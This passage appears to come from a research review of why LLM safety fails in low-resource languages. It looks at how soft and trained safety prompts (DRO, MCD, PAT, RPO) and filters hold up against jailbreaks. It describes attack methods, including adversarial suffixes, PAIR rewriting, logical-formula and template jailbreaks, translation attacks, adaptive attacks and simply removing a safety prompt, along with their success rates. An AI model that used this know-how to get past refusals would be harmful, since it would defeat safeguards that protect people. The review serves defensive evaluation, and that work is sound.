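| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 37 | 6 |
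| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 36 | 6 |

Disabling the same number of random neurons never raised the rate by more than 3 points, so the shared neurons do matter. But disabling them produced only about a sixth to a third of the full increase, although Zhang and colleagues call the two effects comparable. Much of a language's safety seems to depend on neurons it doesn't share with English.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a larger shared part in a later study, *Who Bridges Safety?*, which traced connections between neurons in neighbouring layers, this time in the feedforward parts of the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the safety connections a language shares with English raised the AdvBench rate by 21 points, compared with 29 for disabling all of that language's safety connections. On Qwen3-8B, the increase was 59 points for the shared connections and 50 for all of them. Since disabling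 only some of the connections had a larger effect than disabling them all, the effects evidently aren't additive, and we can't tell from either study exactly how much of refusal is shared.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the English safety neurons, using the jailbreak requests and refusals in English and in translation. These are average attack success rates on MultiJail:

| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
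|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| Random neurons, all languages | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| English safety neurons, English data only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| English safety neurons, all languages | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |
| All weights, all languages | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% |

The row with English data is the closest parallel to DRO. Training in English made Llama much safer but Gemma much less safe, even though it changed the same neurons as the multilingual training. So the languages share mechanisms that multilingual training can use, but they don't share enough for English training to be reliable.

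The protection also extended to languages left out of training. When Zhang and colleagues left out Bengali, the success rate of Bengali attacks on Llama still fell from around 70% to between 13% and 15%. Their table seems to swap the starting rates of the two benchmarks, but the drop is large either way. Its size is less certain, because Miao and colleagues report a starting rate of 50% on MultiJail for the same model in Bengali, rather than 66%.

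It is also unclear how specific the trained neurons were to safety. Zhang and colleagues report training about 0.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters. Attention matrices hold about a sixth of the model's parameters, so the top 3% of their neurons would already make up that 0.5%. But more than 90% of the top neurons for ordinary requests were also among the top neurons for jailbreaks. Discarding them should have left far less than 0.5% to train, so the training may have included general-purpose neurons.

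### Can the model still recognize harm?

A model may answer a harmful request in Swahili because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue mainly for the second explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three models in 23 languages and found that the models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 44% in low-resource ones.

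A direction computed from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, was above 0.85 in most languages (random guessing gives 0.5). But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower, as in the invented Swahili example. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it.

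Aziz and colleagues turned this into a defence that adds the direction to requests that a small classifier labels harmful and removes it from the others. With 64 labelled examples per language, the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence had added the direction to about two-thirds of the harmful requests that the model still didn't refuse, so adding it is not always enough.

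Their harmless requests were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained classifiers on English hidden states and tested them on translations, using either ordinary harmless requests or ones from XSTest that sound dangerous. These are the AUROC values for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
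|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the classifier could barely distinguish a harmful request from one that only sounds harmful. Poor translation may explain some of this, but the classifier also did worse in Telugu than in Arabic and Vietnamese, even though the translations into all three scored about equally well. Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of scarce training text from that of tokenization, which splits Telugu into about eight tokens for each English word.

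A classifier trained in the language itself may still detect the harm. *Minionese* trained such classifiers on harmful requests and harmless versions with the same structure and length. They scored at least 0.85 for Swahili and other mid-resource languages, but were near chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the later layers. The test was easier than XSTest because the harmless versions no longer contained the alarming phrases. Still, the results suggest that a soft prompt trained partly in Swahili could use information that one trained only in English would miss.

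Wang and colleagues attribute successful jailbreaks outside English to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests, but their own separation scores are a poor guide to safety. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two groups were more clearly separated in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22, where 1 is best), yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The distance between requests and the refusal threshold must also matter.

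The XSTest results imply that soft prompts risk causing more false refusals in low-resource languages. DRO and MCD train on few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so their prompts may learn to respond to alarming words, and in Amharic the model might recognize little else in a question.

### Safe refusals and incompetent answers

A model can look safe only because its answers are useless, as Qwen-2.5-7B did in Hausa. Comparing its response to a harmful request with its response to a similar harmless one helps tell the cases apart:

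| Harmful request | Similar harmless request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Gives a useful answer | Safe refusal |
| Refuses | Refuses | Overcaution or poor understanding |
| Gives a broken or irrelevant answer | Gives a broken or irrelevant answer | Incompetence |
| Gives a useful answer | Gives a useful answer | Safety failure |

Aziz and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B in Yoruba fit the second row. The model refused 43.5% of harmful requests, its highest rate in any of the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. The signal-detection measure d′ is about 0.1, so the model barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In Swahili, Gemma 2 9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests and 1.0% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.4.

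Studies count broken answers differently. Zhang and colleagues' judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer fulfilled the harmful intent, so gibberish would make a model look safer. *Minionese* filtered out answers that were very short or in the wrong language, then counted every remaining answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so fluent nonsense would count too. This may inflate some of its highest attack success rates, such as 100% for Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba.

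Models give useful harmful answers in some low-resource languages, so incompetence doesn't fully explain the language gap. In an example from Miao and colleagues, a model answers a general-knowledge question correctly and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. This shows that a model can know a language well enough to be useful and still fail to refuse, although one easy question doesn't prove that it fully understood the harmful request.

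### Does the gap come from the request or the answer?

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, varied the language of the request and the language of the answer separately. They added instructions such as "Please answer in Javanese" and kept only the requests for which the model used the right language every time. These are the attack success rates for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese combined:

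| Language of request | Language of answer | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Low-resource | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| English | Low-resource | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Low-resource | English | 2.9% | 4.1% |

Putting the request in English helped a little on Llama and hardly at all on DeepSeek. Asking for an answer in English removed most of the gap on both. The models apparently detected much of the harm in requests written in low-resource languages but were less likely to refuse in those languages. But the instruction to answer in English is part of the input, so it may also have changed how the models processed the request.

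E-Proxy, a defence by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, uses the model's English safety training. It fine-tunes the model on harmful requests in English, each paired with an instruction to answer in another language and a refusal in that language. The researchers made 500 examples from 50 AdvBench requests and ten languages. The average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 10.9% to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 22.4% to 0.9% for DeepSeek-7B, even though most of the test requests were not in English.

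Training on translated requests did almost as well on safety, with rates of 1.1% and 2.2%. But it cut Llama's score on a multilingual exam from 47.0% to 25.2%, while E-Proxy cut it to 44.2%. The exam doesn't measure false refusals, which are a concern because E-Proxy trains only on refusals. All ten test languages also appeared as answer languages in training, so the experiment didn't test whether safety carries over to languages left out of training.

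If the gap comes largely from the answer, that could explain why MCD does better than DRO. Both methods train on the hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. When the question is in Irish, that state already reflects the need to answer in Irish, which never happens in DRO's English training. Adding "Please answer in Irish" to DRO's English questions might provide some of the same benefit without translating them.

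### Which explanations have researchers tested on soft prompts?

Only part of this account rests on experiments with soft prompts:

| Explanation | Test | With soft prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety prompt works by moving requests along a refusal direction | Plots of hidden states, and DRO without its refusal loss | Yes, in English |
| Training on several languages gives broader protection | Attack success rates for DRO, the mixture and MCD | Yes, but without measuring why |
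| Languages share a refusal direction | Adding or removing the direction | No |
| Languages share safety neurons | Disabling or training the neurons | No |
| Low-resource requests have low or overlapping harm scores | Classifiers on hidden states | No |
| The gap comes largely from the answer | Changing the answer language, and fine-tuning | No |

In Li and colleagues' tests, MCD protected Qwen-2.5-7B in Italian and Arabic. This fits the idea of a shared direction, since Wang and colleagues found one in the same model for both languages.

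DRO made OpenChat-3.5 and Qwen-2.5-7B less safe in Greek, which is harder to explain because Aziz and colleagues do not class Greek as a low-resource language. Adding a refusal direction applies the same vector to every request, whereas a soft prompt's effect depends on the request's tokens. So even if Greek and English share a refusal direction, a soft prompt trained in English may not move Greek requests along it.

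## Does a safety prompt hold against attacks it was not trained on?

Li and colleagues tested MCD only on plain requests, so its low scores apply only to direct requests for harmful help, in one language or another. A determined attacker can also add text that makes a refusal less likely and, if they know about the soft safety prompt, search for text that defeats that particular prompt. Researchers have tried some of these attacks on DRO and similar trained prompts, but hardly ever outside English.

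### Three levels of test

Tests of a safety prompt differ in how hard anyone tries to get around it:

- Plain requests ask for something harmful in wording that the prompt did not meet in training.
- Static attacks add or substitute text that someone prepared beforehand, often for a different model.
- Adaptive attacks come from someone who knows the defence and adjusts the attack until it works on the protected model.

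A static attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack never suited the model, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that the defence works. Adaptive attacks give better evidence because real attackers also choose their approach after the defence is in place.

All of MCD's tests are at the plain level. The requests contain no trick other than translation, which makes some models more likely to comply. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues write that relying on safety prompts alone is ineffective against other forms of jailbreak. They report no experiment to support this, so the evidence has to come from tests of other trained prompts.

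### DRO and adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, often gibberish, that a program selects to make a model more likely to comply with the request before it. Zheng and colleagues added suffixes generated using Llama-2-chat to 100 AdvBench requests and tested them on all eight models in their study. The table compares compliance with and without the suffixes.

| Defence | Eight models, plain | Eight models, with suffixes | Llama-2-chat, plain | Llama-2-chat, with suffixes |
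|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 54.1% | 0% | 2% |
| Text safety prompt | 10.3% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain prompt tuning | 6.8% | 9.4% | 3% | 27% |
| DRO | 1.4% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |

DRO has the lowest average, but the attack was weak. Without a defence, the suffixes raised average compliance by less than five points, and both versions of OpenChat complied slightly less often with the suffixes than without them. So for most of the models, this test largely repeats the one with plain requests.

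Llama-2-chat is the exception, because the suffixes came from that model. It complied with only 2% of the requests when unprotected, so plain prompt tuning created a weakness that the model barely had before. DRO's prompt did not have this effect. MCD's losses resemble DRO's, which is mildly reassuring, but Li and colleagues did not test MCD this way.

This is a static test even for Llama-2-chat. The suffixes already existed when Zheng and colleagues added the trained prompts, so they were not optimized against those prompts. An attacker who searched for suffixes with the DRO prompt in place might find others that work.

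### Training a prompt against an attacker

To help a prompt resist new attacks, a trainer can include an attacker in the training, which is called adversarial training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a loop of searching for inputs that make the model misbehave, then training the model to handle them. The report adds that total robustness to jailbreaks might not be possible. Two methods from 2024 use this loop to train a prompt while leaving the model frozen.

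Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, train a defence text D of 15 tokens against an attack text A of 20 tokens. For a harmful request x and a harmless question b, the two sides take turns to lower their own loss:

L_attack(A) = −log p(compliant answer | D, x, A)

L_defence(D) = −α log p(good answer | D, b) − (1 − α) log p(refusal | D, x, A)

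The attacker wants the model to begin a compliant answer. The defender wants the model to refuse the same input but still answer harmless questions well, and α sets the balance between these two goals. Suppose α is 0.5 and a change to D raises the probability of a refusal from 10% to 40% but lowers the probability of a good answer to a harmless question from 40% to 10%. The two effects cancel exactly, so the change does not improve the training objective.

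D must consist of real tokens, so the trainer can't adjust it by small amounts as with a soft prompt. At each position, the method uses gradients to list 256 promising replacement tokens. It then tries 512 randomly chosen replacements and keeps the best. The result reads as gibberish, but anyone can print it or paste it into a text-only interface, which is its main practical advantage over a soft safety prompt.

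Mo and colleagues trained on 25 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 ordinary search questions. They compared their Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) with DRO and other defences on five attacks. These are the success rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Attack | No defence | DRO | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 92% | 2% | 1% |
| Readable attack text (AutoDAN) | 72% | 22% | 5% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 56% | 0% | 0% |
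| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 79% | 12% | 1% |
| Rewriting by another model (TAP) | 55% | 14% | 2% |

DRO did well for a prompt trained without any attacks. Suffix attacks succeeded only 2% of the time, but this result was a poor predictor for the other attacks, one of which succeeded more than a fifth of the time. On Llama-2-7B, which has had more safety training, both methods reduced the average attack success rate from 32.6% to about 1%.

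PAT had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained against suffixes and on requests from the same benchmark. One baseline also looks wrong, because a written reminder to behave responsibly left all five of Vicuna's rates exactly unchanged but cut Llama-2's average to 1.4%. The attacker had no access to the defence in these tests, so the attacks were closer to static than adaptive.

Because PAT's defence is ordinary text, Mo and colleagues could also use it on closed models. They included harmful requests in Bengali, making this one of the few tests of a trained safety prompt in a low-resource language. PAT cut the success rate of these requests from 13% to 0% on GPT-3.5 and from 9% to 1% on GPT-4. Mo and colleagues suggest that gibberish carries over between languages better than plain English does. The evidence for this is thin, because the written reminder cut the same rates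 to 4% and 2%. If they are right, DRO may not share this advantage, since its vectors stay close to the English words they started from.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, put their trained text after the request. Their method, RPO, chooses a suffix S of 20 tokens to minimize

L(S) = −log p(refusal | J*(x), S)

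where J*(x) is the request after the most effective available jailbreak. The candidates were adversarial suffixes, rewriting by another model (PAIR) and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. Every 50 steps, the trainer generated new versions of the first two with the current S in place, then selected whichever of the three came closest to a compliant answer. This should stop S from adapting to only one kind of attack. Unlike PAT, RPO trains on no harmless requests, so its loss includes no penalty for refusing them.

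Zhou and colleagues trained S on Llama-2-7B and reused it on other models. On JailbreakBench, it stopped every adversarial suffix on all six models and cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6%. The handwritten jailbreaks were part of the training, but they still worked 70% of the time on Vicuna-13B, compared with 79% without a defence. They had never worked on Llama-2-7B, so training on that model probably did little to make S effective against them.

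A second benchmark, HarmBench, included four attacks that RPO had not trained on. The table gives average success rates without and with RPO.

| Model | Two attacks from training | Four new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 58% → 25% | 43% → 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% → 6% | 4% → 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% → 19% | 21% → 18% |
| GPT-4 | 28% → 20% | 15% → 13% |

RPO removed a smaller share of the new attacks than of the familiar ones on all four models, and only about a tenth of the new ones on the two GPT models. A familiar attack can apparently also get through when it carries an unfamiliar request. PAIR was one of the attacks used in training, but on HarmBench, which covers kinds of harm missing from the training requests, PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%.

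Zhou and colleagues also state that their theory guarantees better robustness even against unseen attacks. Their bound for a fixed set of requests amounts to this:

gain against a new attack ≥ gain against the training attack + share of requests on which the new attack is stronger

Taken literally, the formula for the bound implies that protection increases as the new attack gets stronger. The paper's explanation of the formula is correct that protection may instead get worse, so the bound can't serve as a guarantee.

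The suffix also lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 6.57 to 5.96 on Vicuna-13B and from 8.32 to 7.81 on GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues report no unnecessary refusals, but the models sometimes mentioned the suffix in answers to short questions.

### How the two prompts fared later

PAT and RPO held up fairly well in adaptive tests by their own developers. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past RPO and most of the 11 other defences it tested, and *TAO-Attack* (2026) overcame PAT and RPO for most requests. There seem to be no published adaptive tests of DRO or MCD. There is little reason to expect a soft prompt to do better than PAT or RPO, particularly one trained without an attacker.

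Even without adaptive attacks, it is hard to tell how much RPO helps. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models and used three automated judges to label the same answers. One judge checked for standard refusal phrases, another was given only the answer, and the third was given the answer and a description of the harmful behaviour. Whether RPO appeared to reduce or increase successful attacks depended on the judge. MCD's safety scores all come from a single judge, so they could also depend on which judge was used.

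Hong and colleagues also found that a defence can turn a safe answer into a harmful one. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the text safety prompt made Qwen-2.5-7B more likely to answer harmful requests in English.

### Static attacks in ten languages

Atil and colleagues provide the widest evidence on attacks across languages. They tested two attacks on six models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), using HarmBench and AdvBench requests in ten languages. One attack restates the request as a logical formula, and the other puts it in a fixed template that earlier researchers had optimized for GPT-4o. Both attacks are static, meaning they don't change in response to a defence.

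Averaging their HarmBench results over the six models gives these rates of harmful answers:

| Languages | Plain requests | Logical formula | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (English, German, Chinese, Spanish) | 8% | 52% | 62% |
| Medium-resource (Turkish, Arabic, Korean) | 16% | 51% | 66% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Telugu, Swahili) | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The models were safest in high-resource languages when given plain requests, but least safe in them when given the logical formula. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at understanding an unusual request in a language they know well, while their safety training doesn't cover requests in that form. In Telugu, a model may fail to understand the formula and so give no useful answer, harmful or otherwise.

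Other results fit this explanation. The formula worked on GPT-4o, a capable model, almost as often in Telugu (54.5%) as in English (61%), while its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 80% in English to 19% in Telugu. Hong and colleagues found that small open models gave a harmful answer to the plain request but not to the rewritten one in about 20% of cases, compared with 4% for closed models. Some of the apparent safety in low-resource languages may therefore disappear as models improve.

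The template results are mixed, although Atil and colleagues state the reversal as a general finding for both attacks. The three smallest models gave harmful answers about 98% of the time in English and 63% in Telugu, which fits the claim. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. On average, the template worked about equally well in all three groups of languages.

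The study also tested two simple defences. The first is a text prompt, adapted from Self-Guard, that asks the model to check its own answer. On HarmBench, it blocked at least two-thirds of the attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o without it, in every language. On Claude Sonnet 4, it blocked at least 94% of the successful template attacks in each of the nine languages where any had succeeded.

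The prompt was unreliable on weaker models. In six of the ten languages, it stopped fewer than a tenth of successful template attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised that model's rate of harmful answers to plain requests in English from 11.5% to about 27.5%. On Llama-3.1-70B, it raised the template's success rate in English from 47.5% to about 84.5%. Atil and colleagues attribute the pattern to stronger models following instructions better. The languages that were least safe without the prompt tended to remain the least safe with it.

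The best-looking results in low-resource languages may be unreliable. On HarmBench, the prompt appeared to stop every logical-formula attack in Telugu on all three small models. On AdvBench, it stopped 41% of these attacks on one model and 12% on another, and made the third slightly less safe. The reported rates exclude answers that the judge marked as invalid, so a prompt that makes a model write nonsense in Telugu would look like a good defence.

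The second defence is a small classifier that reads the answer and blocks it if it seems harmful. Atil and colleagues trained it only on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain requests, then tested it on all six models' answers to both attacks. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers it catches with the share of answers it flags that are harmful. Its best scores were 0.87 for the formula and 0.89 for the template, but only 0.68 for other models' answers to plain requests.

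They conclude that harmful answers are easier to detect under attack, but F1 also depends on how common harmful answers are. With the template, 64% of all answers were harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would score about 0.78. For plain requests, about 16% of answers were harmful, and the same filter would score 0.28. The classifier therefore worked on attacks it had never seen, but less well than its scores suggest.

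### Recognizing known attacks in new languages

A defence can transfer well to new languages and still miss new kinds of attack. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a filter that makes the difference easy to see. It stores 13,811 harmful prompts in English, each as a vector from a multilingual embedding model, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors in any language. For a new request x, the filter computes

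s(x) = max over stored prompts c of f(x)ᵀc

where f(x) is the request's vector and all vectors have length 1. It blocks the request if s(x), its similarity to the closest stored prompt, is above a threshold. Nothing in the filter needs training for Russian, Chinese or Arabic, the three languages they tested besides English.

The evaluation used four benchmarks. The first two contain mostly standard attack templates, and the first comes from the same dataset as the stored prompts. The other two, JailbreakBench and Aegis 2.0, contain more varied requests. The next table gives the AUROC and the share of harmful requests the filter catches when it may block at most 1% of harmless ones.

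| Benchmark | AUROC, English | AUROC, translations | Harmful requests caught, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, same dataset | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.81 | 20% to 26% |
| Templates, other dataset | 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.88 | 79% to 92% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 14% to 23% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.59 to 0.63 | 3% to 6% |

The filter caught most attacks in the second set of templates, even after translation, but almost none in Aegis 2.0. It did just as badly on Aegis 2.0 in English, so language explains little of this failure. The filter flags requests that resemble its stored prompts, and the varied requests in Aegis 2.0 often don't.

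Alanova and colleagues also found that the filter reduced successful attacks on three target models by an average of 96% and 50% on the two template benchmarks, 44% on JailbreakBench and 19% on Aegis 2.0. The 96% is surprising because the strict setting caught only about a quarter of harmful requests on that benchmark. A looser threshold probably explains the difference. Elsewhere in the paper, the full set of stored prompts catches 98% of harmful English requests on the same benchmark but also blocks 80% of the harmless ones.

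A soft safety prompt acts inside the model and doesn't compare requests with a list, so it may generalize differently. But tests of soft prompts can also leave out new types of attack. The Portuguese prompt-injection study tested new languages but no new types of injection. MCD's tests in Italian and Arabic included no attacks, so they can't show whether the prompt would resist one in either language.

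### Leaving the prompt out

Anyone who runs an open model can also remove the safety prompt instead of attacking it, which restores the model's original behaviour. For Zheng and colleagues' eight models, that would raise average compliance with plain AdvBench requests from 1.4% to 49.4%.

PAT and RPO have the same limitation. In their threat model, Zhou and colleagues assume that users can't access system-level parts of the input, such as the system prompt, which is reasonable only for a hosted service.

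Safety built into a model's weights is harder to remove than a soft prompt, which can simply be left out. Hong and colleagues list further fine-tuning among the known ways to overwrite a model's safety training, but fine-tuning takes some data, computing power and skill.
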